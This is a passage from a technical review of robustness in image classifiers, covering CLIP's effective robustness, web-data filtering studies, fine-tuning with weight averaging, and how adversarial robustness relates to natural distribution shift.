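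The caption models in this experiment were weak (the best basic version had an ImageNet accuracy of 31.5%), so the experiment alone can't rule out that captions matter more in a large, accurate model. A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. The team first trained a network on the pictures alone with SimCLR, which teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of pictures whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class.

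| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all the captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Pictures alone, then class names | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The second network never used a language model, and its effective robustness was close to CLIP's.

Prompts made no real difference either. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred combinations of templates, class names and synonyms, and also put random words around the class name. Some combinations raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing random answers into a model's predictions has the same effect. Finally, several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet pictures gave little or no effective robustness, so the contrastive loss is not enough on its own to produce it.

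The remaining explanation is the choice of pictures. Captions still help indirectly, because they let developers train on a varied collection without paying people to label it. The argument is convincing, but it works mostly by ruling out other explanations and does not identify which property of web pictures raises a model above the line.

### Have these models already seen the test styles?

Models trained on web collections may rise above the line because those collections contain pictures much like the test pictures. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are out of distribution for a network trained on ImageNet photographs, but the web is full of drawings. A similar suspicion, that web collections also contain blurry and noisy pictures, led to LAION-C. Two studies by overlapping teams tested the explanation by removing pictures from LAION and retraining CLIP.

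Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first measured the overlap, using an existing CLIP model to score how similar two pictures are in content and style. About 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-duplicate in LAION, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the drawings with near-duplicates in LAION, but only 35% of those with no close counterpart there.

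Such a correlation could arise because common kinds of drawing are also easy ones, so the team intervened. For each test picture t, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION picture x that was more similar still:

$$\text{remove } x \text{ if } s(t,x) > \max_{z\,\in\,\mathrm{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

After this step, the test images are no closer to the web collection than to ImageNet. The starting dataset combined deduplicated LAION with ImageNet, about 201 million images in total.

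| Pictures removed | Number removed (millions) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| Too similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Too similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
| Too similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

The losses in accuracy are modest. A model on the ImageNet line with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, and even the model trained without the first 8.3 million pictures scored some 30 points higher. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches between training and test pictures explain only a small part of CLIP's success.

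Their method removes a sketch of a dog if it resembles a sketch in the test set, but leaves many sketches of other things. The team acknowledged this gap in the 2023 paper, but thought nobody could define a style well enough to remove all of it. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to do so in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labeled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand, mainly according to whether fine texture was intact, and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions. They estimated that at least 6.4% of the pictures left after the 2023 removals, or roughly 12 million, were renditions.

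They then collected 57 million LAION pictures, almost all of them photographs, and trained CLIP on them from scratch. For comparison, they trained the same model on 57 million random LAION pictures, and on the photograph collection with 13 million of its photographs replaced by renditions. They also removed photographs from the rendition test sets, and renditions from the photograph test sets, before computing these averages.

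| Training pictures (57 million each) | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random LAION pictures | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half. On most individual rendition sets, accuracy was about 0.4 times that of a model trained on random LAION pictures, and this ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training pictures. Putting renditions back restored the accuracy and barely reduced accuracy on photographs. The true effect may be slightly larger, because the filter was about 98% precise and as many as a million of the 57 million "photographs" could be something else.

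The two studies are compatible. CLIP needs many drawings in its training data, but none has to be much like the test drawing. Once it has trained on many drawings, ordinary photographs help too, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

The 2024 paper goes further and calls the OOD generalization of web-trained models an illusion. That is a fair description for renditions, but the same experiments are evidence against it for photographs taken in unfamiliar ways. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered LAION, so familiarity with drawings cannot be the reason for CLIP's advantage there. Web photographs may include odd angles and cluttered rooms like ObjectNet's. In the 2023 study, removing the 266,000 pictures closest to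 ObjectNet lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, but that removal had the same weakness as the one for sketches.

### Changing the ID test set

If a model's training pictures include drawings, ImageNet accuracy is an incomplete measure of its ID accuracy. Shi and colleagues showed that the choice of ID test set can reverse a comparison, and they applied their two-score baseline to models trained on LAION. They held out LAION pictures as a test set and labeled them automatically, using the class names in the captions. They predicted OOD accuracy first from ImageNet accuracy alone and then from accuracy on both test sets. The entries below are average effective robustness in percentage points.

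| Shifted test set | Small LAION models, ImageNet only | Small LAION models, both sets | OpenCLIP, ImageNet only | OpenCLIP, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 | 38.9 | −1.3 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 | −1.4 |
| **Average** | **6.0** | **0.0** | **22.6** | **1.3** |

The small models, each trained on 15 million LAION pictures, helped to determine the fit. OpenCLIP, a public reproduction of CLIP, did not, so its columns are the better test. Adding the second ID score removes nearly all of OpenCLIP's apparent robustness, except for 7.5 points on ImageNet-R. The second score also improves the fit, raising R² across 107 models from 0.216 to 0.982 on ImageNet-R.

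Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are generally no more robust than standard classifiers. This follows from their definition of robustness, which adjusts for a model's accuracy on LAION pictures. But at least 7.9% of LAION consists of renditions, by the 2024 team's estimate, so that accuracy partly measures how well a model classifies renditions, and adjusting for it removes some of what people want to know. The adjustment shows that CLIP has no advantage on unfamiliar pictures beyond what its LAION accuracy explains, but CLIP is still a better choice than a ResNet-50 for classifying drawings.

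### Why fine-tuning loses robustness

Most CLIP users want higher accuracy on their own task than zero-shot classification gives, so they fine-tune the model on labeled examples. This often removes part of its advantage on shifted data. The next table shows the large CLIP model before and after training a new final layer on ImageNet.

| Test set | Zero-shot accuracy (%) | Fine-tuned accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
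|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 75.9 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 84.2 | −4.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 57.4 | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | 70.0 | 66.2 | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.3 | −1.9 |

ImageNetV2 is the only shifted set on which the model's accuracy rises, but even there the model ends up only slightly above the line. For a model with 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet, the line predicts 75.4% on ImageNetV2, so effective robustness falls from about 6 points to half a point.

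Fine-tuning minimizes error on ImageNet photographs, and that objective does not protect accuracy on other images. If a texture or background helps to identify ImageNet's lemons, training gives it more weight, even if it is useless for recognizing a drawing of a lemon. In this table, the image encoder did not change, so the information needed to recognize drawings was still available, but the new final layer made worse use of it. Fine-tuning the whole network can also change the encoder.

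Wortsman and colleagues found that more aggressive fine-tuning, for example with a higher learning rate, improves ImageNet accuracy more but can greatly reduce accuracy on shifted data. Small changes in the settings can also have a large effect on accuracy on shifted data, and ImageNet accuracy alone is not enough to identify the best settings. Fang and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Andreassen and colleagues that effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning.

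### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues' remedy, WiSE-FT, takes one extra step after ordinary fine-tuning. If θ₀ stands for all the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned one, the final model uses

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

with α between 0 and 1. They recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the data to come. The result is a single network of the same size, so it costs no more to run.

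When fine-tuning changes only the final layer, averaging the two models' weights is the same as averaging their class scores. An invented example shows how the average can beat both models. For a photograph of a strawberry, the zero-shot model scores "strawberry" 2.0 and "pomegranate" 2.2, while the fine-tuned model scores them 5.0 and 3.0. For an embroidered strawberry, the zero-shot model scores them 4.0 and 1.0, and the fine-tuned model 2.0 and 2.6. Each model narrowly gets one picture wrong, but the averages are 3.5 against 2.6 for the photograph and 3.0 against 1.8 for the embroidery, so the combined model gets both right. Wortsman and colleagues' experiments with final layers also suggest that the method works because the two models' predictions complement each other.

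Averaging also works for whole networks, which is more surprising. The average of two unrelated networks is usually no more accurate than a network with random weights. But a fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot weights, and accuracy stays high along the straight path between the two. Researchers had seen such paths before between networks with a shared training history, but why OOD accuracy also stays high along them is an open question.

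On ImageNet and the five shifted sets in the table, WiSE-FT raised accuracy under shift by 4 to 6 points over earlier fine-tuning methods and ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. It also worked on six other shifts. With α at 0.5, the gains over ordinary fine-tuning were:

| Shifted test set | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 2.1 |
| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images) | 3.5 |
| iWildCam-WILDS (wildlife cameras) | 6.2 |
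| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | 9.0 |
| YTBB-Robust (video frames) | 23.2 |

Accuracy on the original data fell by at most 0.3 points. Few robustness methods have improved accuracy on so many different natural shifts with so small a loss.

Shi and colleagues independently tested WiSE-FT on CLIP models they had trained on LAION. When they measured effective robustness against ImageNet accuracy alone, it averaged −1.3 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.3 with WiSE-FT. When they used both ID test sets, the averages were 2.0 and 4.7, so WiSE-FT kept a smaller advantage. They hesitate to draw a firm conclusion because it is unclear what counts as ID data for a network with averaged weights.

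Weight averaging has also been used outside image classification. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages the weights of an early and a late checkpoint of a language model, to combine the early checkpoint's varied answers with the late checkpoint's higher accuracy on a single try.

Fine-tuning can also target robustness directly. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) trains a network to base its predictions on meaningful parts of an object, such as a bird's beak and wings. A language model lists the parts for each class, and a second model locates them in the images. The training objective rewards the network for relying on those regions and penalizes it for relying on the rest of the image. Another term keeps its predictions close to the original ones, because accuracy collapses without it. With only 1,500 images, three from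 each of 500 ImageNet classes, the method improved accuracy on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and two other shifted sets, and largely preserved ImageNet accuracy. Accuracy also improved on classes left out of the fine-tuning, so the network had probably learned something more general than the parts of those 500 classes.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on these test sets often compare methods on one fixed, fairly small network, so their best scores can be well below what larger models reached years ago. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) compares more than 20 ways of adapting a small CLIP model to unlabeled test images. The last column of the table gives the large CLIP model's zero-shot scores from 2021.

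| Test set | Small CLIP, no adaptation (%) | Small CLIP, best adaptation, June 2026 (%) | Large CLIP, 2021 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7 | 71.1 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 60.9 | 64.0 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0 | 79.3 | 88.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.9 | 58.4 | 77.2 |
| ObjectNet | – | – | 70.0 |
| ImageNet-C | 25.5 | 30.9 | – |

The 2026 comparison did not include ObjectNet. Its ImageNet-C scores are average accuracies, and 30.9% is far below the 59% that a ResNet-50 reached with DeepAugment and AugMix in Mintun and colleagues' tests, but the two figures are comparable only if they average over the same corruption severities.

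TPS, the method with the best scores on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, makes altered copies of each test picture, keeps the ones on which CLIP is most confident, and uses them to shift the numbers that represent each class name. Most of its benefit came from having many copies and filtering them well, while extra rounds of adjustment added less than a point. On ImageNetV2, TPS seems to move CLIP along the line instead of further above it. It raises accuracy by 3 points there and by 3.6 on ImageNet, so effective robustness, measured against Baek and colleagues' line, falls from about 7 points to about 6.

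No method was best on every kind of shift. BATCLIP, which had the highest score on ImageNet-C, reached only 76.0% on ImageNet-R. R-TPT raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 47.9% to 53.1% but lowered it to 4.5% on ImageNet-C.

Improvements in pretraining on ImageNet have been smaller. In *Separators for Enhancing Autoregressive Pretraining in Vision Mamba*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the next part of a picture, with several pictures joined into one long sequence. It averaged 56.8% accuracy on five ImageNet robustness sets, compared with 55.1% for an earlier method that used one picture at a time. These averages do not show whether the network rose above the line.

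## How does this differ from robustness against deliberate attack?

ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C contain the same pictures for every model. In a deliberate attack, somebody studies one particular model and alters the pictures to make that model fail, so the test changes with the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the two kinds of robustness into formulas. Corruption robustness is an average over a set C of corruptions c:

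$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(f(c(x))=y)\right]$$

Adversarial robustness is a minimum over small changes δ:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p<b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

The number b limits the size of the change. Taken literally, the second formula adds the same δ to every picture. Researchers normally let the attacker choose a new δ for each one, which gives the adversarial accuracy:

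$$\mathrm{adv}_D(f) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le b\right]$$

Two common measures of the size of δ are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single color value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, so each color value can change by at most 8 or 4 of its 255 steps. Artificial fog changes an image far more than that, but it isn't designed to exploit a particular network's weaknesses.

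Nobody can try every possible δ, so researchers run an attack and count the pictures that the network still gets right. If the attack is weak, the measured accuracy is too high. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes such overestimates as common. It therefore uses AutoAttack for every network in its public ranking and invites other researchers to submit attacks designed for a specific defense. A published adversarial accuracy is best read as an upper limit, since a better attack may still lower it.

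### Why ID accuracy does not predict adversarial accuracy

Miller and colleagues point out that attacks do not produce a linear trend. Models with ordinary training usually have little or no accuracy under attack, while several other training methods produce models with substantial accuracy. On a scatter plot, the ordinary models would form a flat row near zero, however accurate they were on unaltered pictures.

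Classifiers with nearly equal ID accuracy can therefore perform very differently under attack. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists two CIFAR-10 networks with clean accuracies of 93.2% and 93.4% on the original test set, but adversarial accuracies of 70.7% and 8.5%.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a picture contains one strong cue and 10,000 weak cues. The strong cue averages 1 in the direction of the correct class, and each weak cue averages 0.01 in the same direction. Every cue has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker may change each cue by at most 0.02.

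| Cues that the classifier uses | Accuracy (%) | After random changes of ±0.02 (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong cue | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| The 10,000 weak cues | 84 | 84 | 16 |
| All of them, weighted for the best accuracy | 92 | 92 | 49 |

Random changes to the weak cues mostly cancel out, but the attacker pushes all the cues in the same direction. 10,000 changes of 0.02 then add up to 200, twice the total that the weak cues contribute on average. Ordinary training still favors using the weak cues because they raise accuracy from 84% to 92%.

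The Gaussian model leads to the same conclusion, because its line depends on a shift chosen without knowledge of the classifiers. If an attacker picks a direction to defeat one classifier, the others lose more accuracy the more closely their weights resemble the target's, and their ID accuracy no longer predicts their accuracy under the attack. Keeping only pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified had a similar effect on ImageNet-A.

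When the attacker tailors the change to each linear classifier, the loss on the probit scale depends on the norm:

$$\text{loss}_{\ell_2} = \frac{b}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{loss}_{\ell_\infty} = \frac{b}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_1}{\lVert\theta\rVert_2}$$

Here σ is the noise in each direction, θ is the classifier's list of weights, ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and ‖θ‖₂ is the length of θ. Under an ℓ2 limit, every classifier loses the same amount, so the trend is technically still a line, but with the values in Miller and colleagues' simulation, every classifier's accuracy would fall to practically zero. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the ratio ‖θ‖₁/‖θ‖₂ ranges from 1, for a classifier with a single nonzero weight, to √d, for one that spreads its weight evenly over d inputs. In the example above, it is 1 for the strong cue and 100 for the weak ones. ID accuracy does not determine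 this ratio, so classifiers with equal ID accuracy can have very different accuracy under attack.

### Adversarial training and natural shifts

The most widely studied defense is adversarial training, which runs an attack during training. For each training picture, the attack searches for a small change that raises the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. The network then learns to give the original label to the altered picture. In symbols, training looks for weights w that solve

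$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le b} L(f_w(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

On ImageNetV2, Taori and colleagues found no sign that training a network against the worst small changes to an image helps it cope better with new photographs. The correlation between robustness to such attacks and effective robustness was −0.05.

Adversarial training raised effective robustness on the two sets of video frames, by an average of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. These tests score a network on the worst of about 20 nearly identical frames, so they resemble a mild attack. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 models had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points, so they classified fewer of the worst frames correctly than an ordinary ResNet-50. Their answers changed less from frame to frame, partly because they were already wrong more often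 on the first frame.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar benefit on ImageNet-P, which measures how often a network changes its answer when an image changes slightly. A defense called adversarial logit pairing made answers considerably steadier, although attackers had already found a way around it. A defense that fails against deliberate attack can therefore still help with small accidental changes.

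In Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-R, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an error 43.5 points higher on renditions than on photographs of the same classes, compared with 56.0 points for a standard ResNet-50. Its drop is also smaller on the probit scale, at about 1.16 against 1.77, so its lower accuracy on photographs does not fully explain the smaller gap. But its error on renditions was still higher, at 68.6% against 63.9%, so the standard network is the better of the two for classifying drawings. Augmentation improves on both.

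### Does adversarial training increase reliance on background cues?

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) gives a reason to expect adversarial training to hurt robustness to some natural shifts. It tests 20 adversarially trained ResNets, covering two depths, two norms and five perturbation limits per norm. The ratio of OOD to ImageNet accuracy was roughly constant across the models on ImageNet-C, but on ObjectNet it was lower for the adversarially trained networks. ObjectNet breaks the usual link between object and background, which ImageNet-C leaves intact. The paper concludes that adversarial training makes networks rely more on spurious features.

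However, dividing by ImageNet accuracy does not fully adjust for the networks' lower starting accuracy. On the ImageNetV2 line that Baek and colleagues fitted, a model with 80% ImageNet accuracy keeps about 86% of it, while one with 60% keeps about 79%, even though both fall on the line and neither is unusually weak. Lower starting accuracy could also explain part of the lower ratio on ObjectNet, so comparing the networks with the line for standard models would be a better test.

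A later theoretical paper, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), studies training data with a spurious correlation, for example one that holds for 95% of the pictures, and test data without it. In its analysis, the effect of adversarial perturbations depends on both the strength of the correlation and how easily the features separate the classes, so a result from one dataset may not carry over to another.

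*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compares 55 ImageNet models and finds that, among models with the same architecture, those more robust to attacks tend to be less robust to natural shifts. Pretraining on more data helped with natural shifts, and adversarial training helped with attacks.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on defenses rarely report the clean accuracy that the same design reaches with ordinary training. Bunzel collected those missing figures in July 2026 for 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench. The last column below covers only the 90 networks for which a published score exists for exactly the same design. (CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.)

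| Dataset and attack limit | Networks | Average clean accuracy (%) | Average adversarial accuracy (%) | Change in clean accuracy against the same design (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | −8.5 |

On average, the 30 networks misclassify about 27 of every 100 ImageNet pictures, compared with about 18 for the ordinary versions of the same designs. Only one is more accurate than its ordinary version, by 0.4 points. If these networks lie on the usual ImageNetV2 line, as the lack of a correlation there suggests, a loss of 8.5 points on ImageNet corresponds to a loss of about ten points on ImageNetV2.

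Bunzel also compares the adversarially trained networks with the best ordinary model on each dataset. The average gap on ImageNet is then 17.9 points. This figure is a less useful measure of how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training, because the best ordinary model has a different design and may have had far more training data. Some differences in training recipes also affect the comparison within one design, since the ordinary scores come from published papers and public model libraries.

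The average clean accuracy of the ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, partly because researchers adopted better designs. RobustBench had no networks newer than 2024, so Bunzel's figures may not describe the latest defenses. The most robust ImageNet network in the collection has a clean accuracy of 78.8% and an adversarial accuracy of 62.1%.

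The invented example with 10,000 weak cues suggests why the loss of clean accuracy is hard to avoid. A classifier that drops the weak cues gains 34 points under attack but loses 8 points of clean accuracy. In real classifiers, some of the loss may have other causes, and combining two networks can reduce it. One system in Li and colleagues' results mixes an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one and has a clean accuracy of 95.2% on CIFAR-10 and an adversarial accuracy of 69.5%.

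### Attacks on shifted pictures

An attacker may also alter images that already come from a new source. Li and colleagues tested this with 706 models, nearly all of them adversarially trained. They attacked images with the 15 standard corruptions at all five severities, and images from four natural test sets for each dataset. The natural sets for ImageNet are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Because each model needed 80 rounds of attacks, they replaced AutoAttack with a much faster attack whose results differ from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average.

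The shifted scores below give the corruptions and the natural sets equal weight.

| Network | Clean, ID (%) | Clean, shifted (%) | Adversarial, ID (%) | Adversarial, shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust listed for CIFAR-10 | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 |
| Least robust listed for CIFAR-10 | 83.3 | 64.9 | 43.3 | 25.3 |
| Most robust listed for ImageNet | 78.9 | 45.8 | 59.8 | 23.6 |
| ResNet-50 for ImageNet | 65.0 | 28.4 | 32.0 | 9.2 |

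Adversarial accuracy on ID pictures predicts adversarial accuracy on shifted pictures well. Across the 20 networks in the paper's main CIFAR-10 table, a line fitted to the raw percentages has a slope of 0.72 and an R² of 0.97. Li and colleagues report that this trend is generally even tighter than the one for clean accuracy. But clean ID accuracy had no evident correlation with adversarial accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 pictures and only a weak one on ImageNet.

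A linear trend can therefore reappear under attack when the models compared are all adversarially trained and both axes show adversarial accuracy. However, the more robust network loses more on the probit scale. On CIFAR-10, the most robust network in the table falls by 0.69 and the least robust by 0.50.

The fit also depends on which models the researchers include. Li and colleagues trained 519 of the 706 models themselves, and these were usually weaker than the published ones. Removing weaker models lowered R² considerably for fog, noise and several other shifts, so the line is less reliable for choosing between two leading defenses. One published network lost 46 points of adversarial accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Three other versions of the same method did not have such a large drop.

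Li and colleagues extend the lines to a hypothetical network with perfect ID adversarial accuracy and predict a ceiling of 43% on shifted ImageNet pictures. This extrapolation is shaky because the best ImageNet network they list has only 60% ID adversarial accuracy, and because the ceiling exists only when the lines are fitted to raw percentages. On the probit scale, any rising line reaches 100% when ID accuracy does. The slopes within the measured range are safer evidence. For fog on ImageNet, ten more points of ID adversarial accuracy brought only about one more point on foggy pictures.

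Extra data, augmentation, new network designs and various adversarial training methods barely moved networks off the line. The best result listed is 1.5 points of effective robustness on the shifted images. Training on several sources may be another option. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained models this way and found that robustness to attacks carried over to a source left out of training. How similar the sources looked did not predict how well it carried over.

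Adversarial training can also make clean accuracy a better predictor of accuracy on shifted data. For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report an R² of 0.84 between clean ID accuracy and accuracy on noisy images for adversarially trained models, compared with nearly 0 for ordinary models. They suggest that adversarial training reduces the damage from noise, so models have less room to differ. This fits the Gaussian theory's account of why the linear trend fails under plain noise.

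### A different kind of attack

A defense can also face an attack it was not trained against. An earlier version of Li and colleagues' paper reports the R² between accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack used in training and accuracy under six other attacks, all on in-distribution (ID) images.

| New attack | R² on CIFAR-10 | R² on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ with a higher limit | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ℓ2 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
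| ReColor, which changes colors | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| StAdv, which slightly warps the picture | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| PPGD, which limits the perceived difference | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| LPA, which also limits the perceived difference | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A network's score on the familiar attack predicts its score on a stronger version of that attack well, but barely predicts its score on LPA, an unfamiliar attack. Some training methods do much better against unfamiliar attacks than the line predicts. One of them, hypersphere embedding, ranked 70th on the familiar attack but third overall when the unfamiliar attacks and shifted pictures were included. Its effective robustness was 16.2 points against the unfamiliar attacks but −0.7 on shifted pictures, so coping with new attacks is a separate ability from coping with new pictures.

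### Agreement under attack

Li and colleagues also tested whether agreement follows a line under attack by comparing how often adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks agreed on attacked in-distribution images and on attacked shifted images. The linear fit had an R² of 0.99 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.95 for images with impulse noise.

They do not report whether the agreement line matches the line for adversarial accuracy, so the result does not yet show that agreement can estimate adversarial accuracy without labels.

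Unlabeled pictures also pose a practical difficulty, because an attack normally uses the correct label to decide which answer to push the network away from. The attacker can instead push the network away from its own first answer, but if that answer is wrong, the attack may change it to the right one.
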